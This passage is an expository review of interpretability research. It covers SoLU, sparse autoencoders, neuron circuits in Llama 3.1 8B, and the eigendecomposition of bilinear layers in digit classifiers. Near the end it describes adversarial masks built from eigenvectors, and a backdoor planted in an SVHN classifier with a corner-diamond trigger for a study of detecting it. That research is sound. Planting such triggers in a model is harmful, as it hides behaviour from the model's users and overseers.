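Brown and colleagues compared SoLU with GeLU and conjectured that SoLU reduces the capacity of a model's layers. They point out that their results can't be explained entirely by some models being easier to join than others, because joining a SoLU and a GeLU model in either order raised the loss more than joining a GeLU model to itself. If they are right about capacity, LayerNorm may restore only part of what SoLU suppresses.

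### From redesigned networks to sparse autoencoders

Work on monosemantic architectures continued for a while after SoLU. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tried to get selective neurons by changing how training starts. Their artificial data had 512 features, each present in one of every 64 inputs, so about eight were active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed these features into 64 numbers, and a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover the original 512.

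Since the researchers had created the features, they could activate them one at a time and record every neuron's response. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its summed responses to all features. This is a much stricter test than the one used for SoLU, because small responses to other features count against the neuron.

Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 508 of the 512 features had at least one monosemantic neuron. Those neurons had negative biases, which subtract a fixed amount before ReLU, so ReLU sets weak interference from other features to zero.

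The researchers then set all biases to about −1 at the start of training. No neuron could activate at first, so they let the biases decay slowly towards zero until the neurons began to learn. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, and their loss was about as low as before.

With 256 to 512 neurons, however, the more monosemantic networks had a slightly higher loss than the others, and with more than 512 they had a lower one. Wider layers need more computation, and when the researchers removed connections to reduce it, the loss rose too much. They also tried SoLU, but stopped without clear results because the networks behaved so differently.

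A language model probably has far more features than neurons, so giving each feature its own neuron could require an enormous layer. *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Jermyn and Schiefer later co-wrote with Bricken and others, gave a more basic reason to abandon the approach. The group had expected a monosemantic language model to perform badly but to be very useful for research. After many attempts, they decided that such a model was not achievable, even if they accepted much worse performance.

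Their argument was the example of one on-off neuron and four equally common features, in which the loss is lower when the neuron responds to two features than when it responds to one. A little information theory shows why this is likely to be a general problem. If each feature determines the next token, the loss is

loss = H(token) − H(p)

Here H(token) is the uncertainty about the next token before observing the neuron, and p is the share of inputs on which the neuron fires. H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) measures the information gained by observing the neuron, and it is largest when p is one half. With four features, H(token) is ln 4, or 1.39. H(p) is 0.56 for a neuron that responds to one feature and 0.69 for one that responds to two, so the losses are the same as before.

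Cross-entropy therefore favors a neuron that is active about half the time. If a feature occurs in one input in a thousand, a neuron reserved for it has an H(p) of only 0.008, so using the neuron for hundreds of rare features reduces the loss much more. In an ordinary layer, other active neurons could indicate which of those features is present, but then several neurons would jointly represent each feature, which the design is meant to prevent.

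The result depends on the loss function. Suppose the same network is instead trained to minimize the squared error of its predicted probabilities. If the neuron responds to one feature, the error is 0 in a quarter of cases and 2/3 in the rest, for an average of 0.5. If it responds to two, the error is 0.5 in every case. The two solutions have the same average error, so training does not favor the polysemantic one. The toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues used squared error, which is one reason not to expect their success to carry over to language models.

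Sparse autoencoders also use squared error, because they learn to reconstruct activations rather than predict tokens. Bricken and colleagues could therefore impose sparsity on the autoencoder without the problem they had found in language models. Older methods could also find dictionaries of features, but the researchers worried that these methods were too powerful and might recover features the model itself couldn't access. A sparse autoencoder has nearly the same structure as an MLP layer, so it should have similar abilities. It can also handle billions of examples.

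### Circuits of neurons in ordinary models

Sparse autoencoders have since drawn criticism too. Gerstner and Schütze cite four studies from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did not always outperform simpler methods. Other researchers have returned to studying the neurons of ordinary models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) had already reported clear cases of monosemantic neurons and superposition in language models, which suggests that some features were readable without redesigning the model.

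In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit is a small set of components that accounts for a model's behavior on a particular task. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or about 459,000 in total.

Their main task was subject-verb agreement, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They scored every neuron by its estimated effect on the choice between the two verb forms and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. To test the circuit, they replaced the activation of each neuron outside it with that neuron's average and checked whether the model still preferred the correct form. They then did the same to only the neurons in the circuit, which should remove the preference.

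About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller or more accurate. The researchers made two changes to earlier methods to get this result:

- They used the neurons' activations, between W₁ and W₂. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after W₂, where the choice of axes is arbitrary. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.
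- They estimated each neuron's effect with a method called RelP. It treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by whatever factor the step applied to that particular input, and needs one backward pass through the network where the earlier method took ten.

The researchers also examined how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, 257 neurons had high scores. The researchers picked 23 of them that had particularly meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written, and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

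When they strengthened or weakened the groups one at a time, five of the six changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group had a similar effect, switching the answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

These results weaken the case for redesigning neurons. Neurons seem to have looked less interpretable than they are partly because researchers measured them in the wrong place and with a noisy method. Researchers who want to know which components produce a particular behavior may be able to find them in an ordinary model, without losing performance or introducing the reconstruction errors of a sparse autoencoder.

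However, the neurons in a small circuit need not be monosemantic. A neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text could have a clear role in a task that involves only citations, because the Korean text never appears. The Dallas circuit contains hints of such mixtures. One neuron in its "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The study shows that a few neurons can explain a narrow behavior. It does not show that one description of a neuron would hold in every context, which was the hope behind SoLU. Arora and colleagues say that even their circuits for narrow tasks contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

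The researchers suggest, as a possible explanation for their result, that ordinary architectures may already be making MLP activations sparser. Many recent models use gated MLP layers, which might hold more features without making the activations less sparse. Others use mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only a few of many smaller MLPs. Neither change was an attempt to make models readable.

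## Bilinear layers: an MLP written as pairwise interactions

The gated MLP layers in many recent language models go back to a short paper about performance. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the standard layer with gated linear units (GLUs), an older design in which two matrices process the same input and the layer multiplies their results coordinate by coordinate:

GLU(x) = P · ((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

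Here ⊙ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, σ is a nonlinear function, and P maps the result back to the size of the input. If σ(z) is z · sigmoid(z), the layer is a SwiGLU. Without σ, it is a bilinear layer. Dauphin and colleagues had already suggested this option and traced it to a 2007 paper by Mnih and Hinton.

A GLU has three matrices where a standard layer has two, so Shazeer reduced the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of weights equal. The bilinear version reached a loss of 1.648, compared with 1.677 for ReLU and 1.636 for SwiGLU, so it kept about 70% of SwiGLU's advantage over ReLU without using any activation function. Shazeer did not examine whether the layers were readable and gave no serious explanation for their success.

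The theoretical reasons are still poorly understood, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). In *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026), Queiruga proposes that multiplication produces curved pieces, which fit a smooth function better than the straight pieces of a ReLU network. In one-dimensional tests, doubling the number of parameters cut a GLU's error to about an eighth and a standard MLP's to about a quarter. Queiruga warns that this effect may not dominate in large models.

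### Studying how features are built

*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed the version without σ to make MLP layers easier to analyze. Sharkey worried that the number of features a network represents might grow exponentially with its number of neurons. Nobody had observed this, but if it were true, no one could list all the features. He borrowed an analogy from Chris Olah. A program may accept an enormous number of inputs, but someone who understands its code understands what it does with all of them. Similarly, understanding how a layer builds its output features from simpler ones might be enough.

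Sharkey compares layers in this respect by writing their hidden activations as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where m(x) is a "modifier vector". With ReLU, m is 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for the rest. He argues that for activation functions in general, the only way to find m is to run the layer and divide the activation function's output by its input, which explains nothing.

This slightly overstates the problem for ReLU, because its m depends only on whether each neuron's input is positive. But whether that input is positive depends on all the input features together, as with "bank" and "river" in the earlier example. In a bilinear layer, m(x) is Vx, so each feature makes the same contribution to m whatever other features are present.

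It follows that features interact only in pairs. Suppose the input is x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the directions of two features and a₁ and a₂ are their strengths. Multiplying out (Wx) ⊙ (Vx) gives

a₁²(Wd₁ ⊙ Vd₁) + a₁a₂(Wd₁ ⊙ Vd₂ + Wd₂ ⊙ Vd₁) + a₂²(Wd₂ ⊙ Vd₂)

With three features there are more pairs, but still no term that involves all three at once. A thousand input features form 500,500 pairs, including each feature with itself, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. The smaller number helps only if there are few enough input features to list, and Sharkey leaves that as an empirical question.

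He also wanted to extend the weight analysis that Elhage and colleagues had developed for attention-only models. In a one-layer transformer, the input to the MLP is the sum of the current token's vector and whatever each attention head has copied from other positions. A bilinear layer multiplies this sum by itself, so the result splits into terms for the current token with itself, the current token with each head, and each head with itself and every other head. With eight heads, the sum has nine parts and the result has 81 terms.

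Such terms could correct mistakes that attention-only models make, such as predicting "bay" after "keep … in". A bilinear layer can give the pair "keep" and "in" a separate weight that raises the score of "mind" but not of "bay".

The expansion still takes the attention pattern as given, and Sharkey's equations leave out LayerNorm. The tables are also far too large to read. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, listing how every pair of tokens affects every possible next token would take 125 trillion entries. Sharkey sketched some ways to find the important entries but ran no experiments. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg worked out a practical method in *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) and developed it further with Sharkey and Jose Oramas in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

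### From two weight vectors to an interaction matrix

The hidden activations of a bilinear layer are

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Each neuron uses one row of W, called w here, and the matching row of V, called v. Its activation is the product of two sums:

(w·x)(v·x) = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …)

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each pair of inputs, and the pair xᵢxⱼ has the weight wᵢvⱼ. If we put these weights in a matrix B = wvᵀ, with wᵢvⱼ in row i and column j, the activation becomes

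(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀBx

The right-hand side, called a quadratic form, multiplies each entry of B by its two inputs and adds up the results. The layer is still nonlinear, since doubling x quadruples the activation.

For example, a neuron with two inputs and the weight vectors w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) has the activation x₁x₂, and its matrix B has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the neuron is an AND gate, because it outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

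Each neuron has a matrix like this, and stacking them all gives a three-dimensional array, the bilinear tensor, with entries

bₐᵢⱼ = wₐᵢvₐⱼ

where a is the number of the neuron. One usually multiplies P into the tensor as well, so that a refers to the layer's outputs. In a layer with 512 inputs, 2,048 neurons and 512 outputs, the resulting tensor has about 134 million entries. All of them follow from the layer's 3.1 million weights, so nobody has to store the tensor to use it.

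An analyst usually wants to explain one direction in the output, such as the direction that raises the score of a particular token. Call this direction u. If neuron a contributes to it with weight cₐ (the dot product of u with column a of P), the output along u is xᵀQx, where

Q = c₁w₁v₁ᵀ + c₂w₂v₂ᵀ + …

Pearce and colleagues call Q the interaction matrix for u.

Suppose the layer containing the AND neuron also has a neuron with w = v = (1, −1), whose activation is (x₁ − x₂)². On inputs of 0 and 1, this neuron is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. A direction that adds the two neurons with equal weight gives x₁x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)², which is an OR gate and outputs 1 unless both inputs are 0. The direction's interaction matrix is the sum of the two neurons' matrices.

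### Why only the symmetric part counts

The AND neuron's matrix puts all its weight in row 1, column 2. Swapping w and v would move the weight to row 2, column 1, although x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number. To remove this ambiguity, we can split any square matrix into a symmetric part, which doesn't change when we swap rows and columns, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign:

B = ½(B + Bᵀ) + ½(B − Bᵀ)

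Let A be the antisymmetric part. Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its transpose xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx. It must therefore be zero for every x, so we can keep only the symmetric part. For the AND neuron, the symmetric part has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), which split the pair's weight evenly between the two positions.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric tensors are equal, even if their weights differ. For instance, two other neurons can together reproduce the AND gate. One has w = v = (½, ½) and computes (x₁ + x₂)²/4, and the other has w = (½, −½) and v = (−½, ½) and computes −(x₁ − x₂)²/4. Neither neuron is an AND gate on its own, but their outputs add up to x₁x₂ and their matrices add up to the same Q.

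Unlike with SoLU, it does not matter whether individual neurons in a bilinear layer are readable, because the interaction matrix depends only on what the neurons compute together.

### Splitting the matrix into squares

In a layer with 512 inputs, Q still has 262,144 entries. Pearce and colleagues simplify it with an eigendecomposition. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. A symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on, one for each input dimension, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. In terms of these vectors, the output along u is

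xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector contributes independently because no term multiplies two different eigenvectors. The sign of λ determines whether a term raises or lowers the output.

The AND neuron's matrix has the eigenvalue +½ for (1, 1)/√2 and −½ for (1, −1)/√2. The output is therefore

x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

| Input | Term for (1, 1)/√2 | Term for (1, −1)/√2 | Output |
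|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the input (1, 0), the two terms cancel. With (1, 1), the difference between the inputs is zero, so only the positive term remains. Because the second term contains a square, it behaves like an XOR gate. Either input alone activates it, but both together do not. Pearce and colleagues describe this as typical of eigenvectors with positive and negative parts.

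The decomposition is exact when every term is kept. Keeping only the terms whose eigenvalues are furthest from zero gives a shorter description and the best approximation to Q for that number of terms. Because the eigenvectors are orthogonal, the error in the output is at most the largest absolute value among the dropped eigenvalues times the squared length of x. Pearce and colleagues suggest that bounds on the omitted weights could eventually support safety guarantees, since such bounds hold for all inputs and not just those tested.

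A small eigenvalue can still matter. The OR gate has the eigenvalue 3/2 for (1, −1)/√2 and ½ for (1, 1)/√2. Dropping the smaller one reduces the output for (1, 0) from 1 to ¾ and the output for (1, 1) from 1 to 0, which turns the OR gate into a weaker XOR gate. The squared length of (1, 1) is 2, so its error of 1 is the largest the bound allows.

### When no output direction is known

To get an interaction matrix, one must first choose a direction u. For an image classifier or a very shallow language model, the directions that raise the score of each possible answer are a natural choice. In the middle of a deep network, it may not be clear which directions matter.

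For this case, Sharkey had suggested a higher-order singular value decomposition. Pearce and colleagues use a simple version in three steps:

1. Flatten the symmetric matrix of each output into one long row.
2. Stack the rows into an ordinary matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition, which writes this matrix as a sum of pieces in order of size.

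Each piece combines one output direction with one interaction matrix, and one can then find that matrix's eigenvectors as before.

Suppose the AND and XOR neurons are the layer's two outputs. Their rows are (0, ½, ½, 0) and (1, −1, −1, 1). The largest piece has the output direction (−0.26, 0.97), so it is mostly XOR with a little AND subtracted, and it accounts for 95% of the sum of the squared entries. The other piece has the direction (0.97, 0.26), which is mostly AND. The method finds directions close to the two gates but does not separate them completely. The mostly-XOR piece is larger because the XOR neuron has larger weights, which doesn't necessarily make it more useful to the network.

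### What biases add

The formulas so far have no biases. With biases b and c, a neuron computes

(w·x + b)(v·x + c) = (w·x)(v·x) + c(w·x) + b(v·x) + bc

Pearce and colleagues call the three kinds of terms "interaction", "linear" and "constant". In a standard layer, a bias only shifts the neuron's input, but in a bilinear layer each bias also multiplies the output of the other weight matrix, which creates the linear terms.

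Without biases, a bilinear layer outputs zero when x is zero and gives the same output for x and −x. The AND neuron, for instance, gives 1 for (−1, −1) as well as for (1, 1). With biases b = c = −1, the neuron computes (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1), which is 1 for (0, 0) and 0 for the other three combinations of 0 and 1. This is a NOR gate, which no bilinear layer without biases could compute.

The rest of the method still works if one adds an extra input that always equals 1 and treats the biases as its weights. The NOR gate then has w = (1, 0, −1) and v = (0, 1, −1), and the symmetric part of its interaction matrix is

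| | x₁ | x₂ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| x₂ | ½ | 0 | −½ |
| 1 | −½ | −½ | 1 |

Adding the entries for each pair gives x₁x₂ − x₁ − x₂ + 1, as it should. The eigenvectors now have a third coordinate for the constant, which makes them slightly harder to interpret.

A bilinear layer with biases can in principle approximate any two-input logic gate, but Pearce and colleagues found that trained layers often learned quadratic patterns instead. They left biases out of most of their models without harming performance, though biases did help on an artificial image task that required a learned threshold.

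### Why the same steps fail for ReLU and SwiGLU

Suppose we put a ReLU on one side of the AND neuron, so that it computes x₁ · ReLU(x₂). As Queiruga points out for such gates in general, the neuron is quadratic only while its gate is open. If both inputs equal t, the output is t² for positive t and 0 for negative t. A quadratic function that is zero for all negative t must be zero everywhere, so no single interaction matrix can describe this neuron, even with biases. One could write a separate matrix for each combination of open and closed gates, but a layer with thousands of neurons can have too many combinations to list.

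SwiGLU has no sharp switch, but its activation function contains higher powers. For values near zero,

z · sigmoid(z) = z/2 + z²/4 − z⁴/48 + …

If z = v·x, multiplying the series for Swish(z) by w·x gives products of two inputs, then three, then five, and so on. The first term is half of what a bilinear neuron would compute, but the later terms involve interactions among more than two inputs, which a table of pairs cannot represent. One can still stack the weight matrices of a SwiGLU layer into a three-dimensional array, but *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this array only stores the weights and does not describe how the layer combines its inputs.

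Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, instead derived formulas for the best quadratic approximation to a ReLU layer or a GLU, assuming the layer's inputs follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions. For a small digit classifier, their quadratics explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs on artificial data that imitated the digits.

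This is partly because a ReLU resembles a parabola over the range where most inputs fall. For a single ReLU with a standard normal input z, the best quadratic approximation is about 0.20 + 0.50z + 0.20z², which explains 97% of the variance. But at z = −4, the quadratic gives 1.4 and the ReLU gives 0. The approximation therefore depends on which inputs one expects, and working from weights was attractive mainly because it avoided that dependence.

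An exact analysis therefore needs a model with bilinear layers, but most deployed language models use gated layers with a nonlinearity. According to the survey, one would have to train a new model from scratch. This may be too pessimistic, because Pearce and colleagues had already converted an existing SwiGLU model to bilinear layers by training it further.

### What an exact decomposition does not guarantee

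The eigendecomposition reproduces the layer's output exactly, but the eigenvectors don't necessarily each represent one feature. Pearce and colleagues discuss two ways an eigenvector can fail to do so.

Eigenvectors have to be at right angles to each other, even when the features are not. Suppose an output responds equally to two features and has the value (p·x)² + (q·x)², where p = (1, 0) and q = (1, 1)/√2 are 45 degrees apart. The top eigenvector is (0.92, 0.38), which lies halfway between p and q, and the other is at right angles to it. Neither matches p or q, so reading them one at a time would give a blend of the two features and a contrast between them.

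Superposition makes this worse, because an eigendecomposition gives only as many eigenvectors as there are input dimensions. If an output sums the squared readouts of the three features in the earlier triangle example, its interaction matrix is 1.5 times the identity matrix, so the output is 1.5 times the squared length of x. Every direction is an eigenvector of this matrix, so neither its eigenvectors nor any other decomposition of it can recover the three features.

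The other problem is that a single eigenvector can combine several features. The square ignores the sign of e·x, so a feature that matches an eigenvector's positive part and another that matches its negative part both produce a large activation. If the two never occur together, they never cancel, and training puts little pressure on the model to separate them. Pearce and colleagues expect this to happen more in language models, where only a small share of the possible tokens and features is present at once. In their example, a digit dataset where each image uses only one quadrant, a single eigenvector would probably contain unrelated shapes in all four.

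An analyst who already has a list of input features does not need the eigenvectors. For every pair of features, with directions d and d′, the analyst can calculate the strength of the interaction as dᵀQd′. For the AND neuron, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), each feature has an interaction of 0 with itself and ½ with the other, so neither has any effect alone. Pearce and colleagues take their features for language models from sparse autoencoders. The weights still determine the interactions exactly, but the choice of features now depends on the autoencoder's training data and on how well the autoencoder worked.

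They suggest that applying sparse dictionary learning to the bilinear tensor might remove the need for the directions to be at right angles. A related approach is to interpret several directions together. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes autoencoders that represent a language model's activations with quadratic functions. The directions they found spanned a stable space, but the individual components differed, which is a reason for caution in interpreting any single direction.

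## Reading bilinear weights in image classifiers

Handwritten digits are a convenient first test for weight-based analysis because anyone can judge whether a pattern resembles part of a digit. Pearce and colleagues started with digits in a workshop paper in June 2024. That October, they added two stronger tests in a longer paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. Both papers use MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale images of digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows ten kinds of clothing.

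### From weights to pictures

The network's embedding matrix E turns the 784 pixel values p of an image into a hidden vector x = Ep. A single bilinear layer processes x, and a final matrix computes a score for each of the ten classes. The rows of that final matrix are the output directions.

The eigendecomposition writes the score for a digit as a sum of terms λ(e·x)². Since x = Ep, each term can be traced back to the pixels:

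e·x = e·(Ep) = (Eᵀe)·p

The vector Eᵀe has one number per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture, with positive numbers in blue and negative ones in red. The squared dot product of an image with Eᵀe is large when the image's ink falls mostly on the blue areas or mostly on the red ones. If the ink falls equally on both, the positive and negative terms cancel.

For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, each in a slightly different position, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative eigenvectors are less intuitive, but generally match shapes that a 5 shouldn't have, such as an upward curve at the top right. For clothing, the leading eigenvectors detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. They respond weakly to evenly bright areas because the positive and negative weights there cancel, which doesn't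 happen when an edge falls between them.

A picture of a single eigenvector can still mislead. In the workshop paper, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. Pearce and colleagues expected the top negative eigenvector, which responds to horizontal lines in the middle, to cancel this activation. Another eigenvector combined 1s with different slants in its positive and negative parts.

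The terms also help explain individual decisions. In one example from the October paper, the model misclassified a 2 as a 7 because the digit's flat top and steep diagonal matched the leading eigenvector for 7 better than the curved strokes expected of a 2. In another, a badly drawn 5 matched the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The model classified it correctly because the negative terms for 5 were by far the smallest.

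### How many eigenvectors matter

In the model that Pearce and colleagues illustrate, each digit has 512 eigenvectors, but only a few have eigenvalues far from zero. When the researchers kept only a handful per digit, accuracy fell by about 0.01%, or one image in a test set of 10,000. The workshop paper reported a drop of less than 1% for its own models with ten eigenvectors per digit.

A few eigenvectors may be enough here in part because MNIST is an easy dataset. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a linear model can solve it. Any good digit classifier may need only a few patterns, so the result doesn't show that bilinear layers in general need only a few eigenvectors.

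The researchers also trained networks of the same size from different random starting points and compared their top eigenvectors. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.8 and 0.9, and generally higher for larger networks. Two random directions in a space of 784 pixels would typically have a similarity of about 0.04, although two images of pen strokes would be more similar than that. The top eigenvectors of a network with 30 hidden dimensions still had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.6 to their best matches in a network with 300. The patterns therefore seem to depend more on the task than on randomness in training.

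### Noise, weight decay and overfitting

The pictures are this clear only if the network is trained with regularization (any measure that discourages a network from memorizing its training data). Without it, the eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image. Those pixels are almost always black, so the network had probably memorized a few unusual images. This is obvious in the pictures but wouldn't show up in an accuracy figure.

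The best remedy was to add random Gaussian noise to every pixel during training. In the workshop paper, noise at the input of every layer removed the edge weights and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. On 10,000 images, that would be 29 more correct answers, some of which could be due to chance. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, made the pictures less grainy but lowered accuracy. With both noise and weight decay, the pictures were clearer and accuracy was the same as with neither.

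In an appendix to the October paper, Pearce and colleagues measured how many eigenvalues matter with the formula

(|λ₁| + |λ₂| + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If ten eigenvalues are equally large and the rest are zero, this gives 10. Weight decay lowered the number but changed the eigenvectors little. Noise made each eigenvector depend on fewer pixels but raised the number of eigenvectors that matter. This last result is from the paper's appendix and contradicts the main text, which states that more noise leaves fewer important eigenvectors. The appendix is probably more reliable, since it reports a measurement made for this purpose.

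Other common techniques helped less. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made little difference even at high rates. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels smoothed the patches of overfitting without removing them and produced several copies of the same pattern in different places. Turning random pixels black or white gave lower accuracy and less readable eigenvectors than Gaussian noise.

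### Recovering a hidden rule

Judging whether a picture looks like part of a 5 is subjective. For a test with a known answer, Pearce and colleagues used a challenge that Stephen Casper set in 2023. Casper had labeled the MNIST images "true" or "false" by a secret rule, trained a network on the labels, and asked interpretability researchers to work out the rule from the network. The rule labeled an image "true" if it was similar enough to one particular image of a 1, or to the same image with black and white swapped.

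A single eigenvector can express this rule. Take an image of four pixels with the target (1, 1, 0, 0), whose complement is (0, 0, 1, 1), and the eigenvector (½, ½, −½, −½):

| Image | Overlap with the eigenvector | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Target: (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Complement: (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Half of each: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Squaring gives the target and its complement the same value, so the network can separate both from other images with only a threshold, such as subtracting ½.

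The researchers trained a bilinear network on the same labels and decomposed the direction "true minus false". They consistently found one large positive eigenvalue. Its eigenvector showed the target 1 in one color and the surroundings in the other, and was enough by itself to perform the task. Two much weaker eigenvectors seemed to fit quirks of the training images and disappeared with stronger regularization. This is the artificial task on which biases helped, since without them the network learned patterns that didn't generalize.

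This shows that the method can display a rule the network has learned, which most interpretability methods cannot be shown to do. However, the researchers trained their own network instead of solving Casper's challenge, because his network was a standard convolutional one, to which the method does not apply. They also already knew the answer from *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII* (2023), in which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn published a confirmed solution to the original. According to Pearce and colleagues, that solution required several methods, knowledge of the dataset and a hint about what to look for.

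The rule also suits a bilinear layer unusually well, because one squared term computes almost exactly "similar to an image or to its opposite". A rule with several unrelated conditions would have been a harder test, since the eigenvectors could have blended those conditions.

### Masks that change the answer

In the other test, Pearce and colleagues tried to control the network using the eigenvectors. They built masks, fixed patterns added to every input image, to make the network mistake other digits for a chosen one, such as a 3.

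The pictures of eigenvectors for different digits overlap, so using the picture of a leading eigenvector for 3 as the mask would also activate eigenvectors for other digits. The researchers therefore took ten leading positive eigenvectors and looked for a mask that has an overlap of 1 with the chosen one and 0 with the other nine. The pseudoinverse, which generalizes the matrix inverse to matrices that aren't square, gives the smallest such mask.

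Suppose there are only two pixels and two eigenvectors, with the pictures (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding the first picture to an image would also raise the image's overlap with the second by 0.6. The pseudoinverse instead gives the mask (1, −0.75), whose overlap is 1 with the first picture and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the second. The mask doesn't look like the first picture, just as the masks for 3 don't look like a 3.

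Because each term is a square, a strong mask has a large effect. If an image's overlap with the chosen eigenvector is 0.5 and the mask raises it by 2, the square rises from 0.25 to 6.25, and the terms for the other nine eigenvectors stay the same.

As a baseline, the researchers shuffled the pixels of each mask. A shuffled mask has the same values in random places, so it shows how much accuracy drops from the added brightness and contrast alone. The real masks lowered accuracy much more than the shuffled ones, and the network more often answered with the intended digit. This happened even in a network trained with noise.

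The eigenvectors therefore affect the network's behavior on real images and don't just look meaningful to people. But shuffled masks are a rather weak baseline, because shuffling turns a mask into something like random noise, which this network had learned to ignore. Masks with smooth but irrelevant patterns would have been a harder comparison. The researchers also didn't compare their masks with ordinary attacks, which optimize a mask by running the network many times.

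They also attacked a network trained without regularization, using only pixels near the edge that are active in fewer than 1% of images. This mask worked too, which confirms that the edge weights in the pictures are a real weakness. Building the masks didn't require running the network, but finding the rarely active pixels required the dataset.

### More layers and harder images

In these experiments, one bilinear layer connects the pixels to known output directions. For a two-layer MNIST network, Pearce and colleagues decomposed the second layer first, then used each of its eigenvectors as an output direction for the first layer. For the digit 6, one strong positive second-layer eigenvector relied on sharp strokes specific to a 6, and a strong negative one responded to vague 6-like shapes. The researchers suggested that this helps the network reject digits that merely resemble a 6, but didn't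 test the idea. With 300 dimensions, the procedure gives 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit, and each further layer multiplies that number by 300.

Dooms and colleagues avoid this growth by analyzing all layers together. Their method ranks the directions between two layers by how much they contribute to the whole network's output, rather than by the size of one layer's weights. They tested it on a network with three bilinear layers, using SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers on which a linear model reaches only 23% accuracy. They could remove about 70% of the network's dimensions without reducing its accuracy of about 85%. When they analyzed each layer separately, 83 to 229 dimensions seemed to matter at each of four points in the network, compared with 2 to 13 when they analyzed the layers together.

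The first two layers were almost linear, because about 90% of their interaction weights, measured by norm, involved the constant input that carries the biases. The researchers could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, and the resulting pictures were recognizable digits. They expect networks with more complicated interactions between layers to be harder to read.

On harder images, the bilinear networks of Dooms and colleagues, with one to four layers, were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks. In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) found that bilinear and SwiGLU networks both reached 97.8% accuracy on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST the bilinear network reached 84.6% and the SwiGLU network 86.8%. They proposed a gate that flattens large values, which closed most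 of the gap. With this gate, the leading eigenvectors of the weights were nearly the same as those of a bilinear network, with a similarity of at least 0.95. As with SwiGLU, however, the eigenvectors no longer reproduce the layer's output exactly.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used bilinear weights to look for a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. They continued training a one-layer SVHN network on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in one corner and were labeled 9. The network then classified 96% of images with the diamond as 9, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%.

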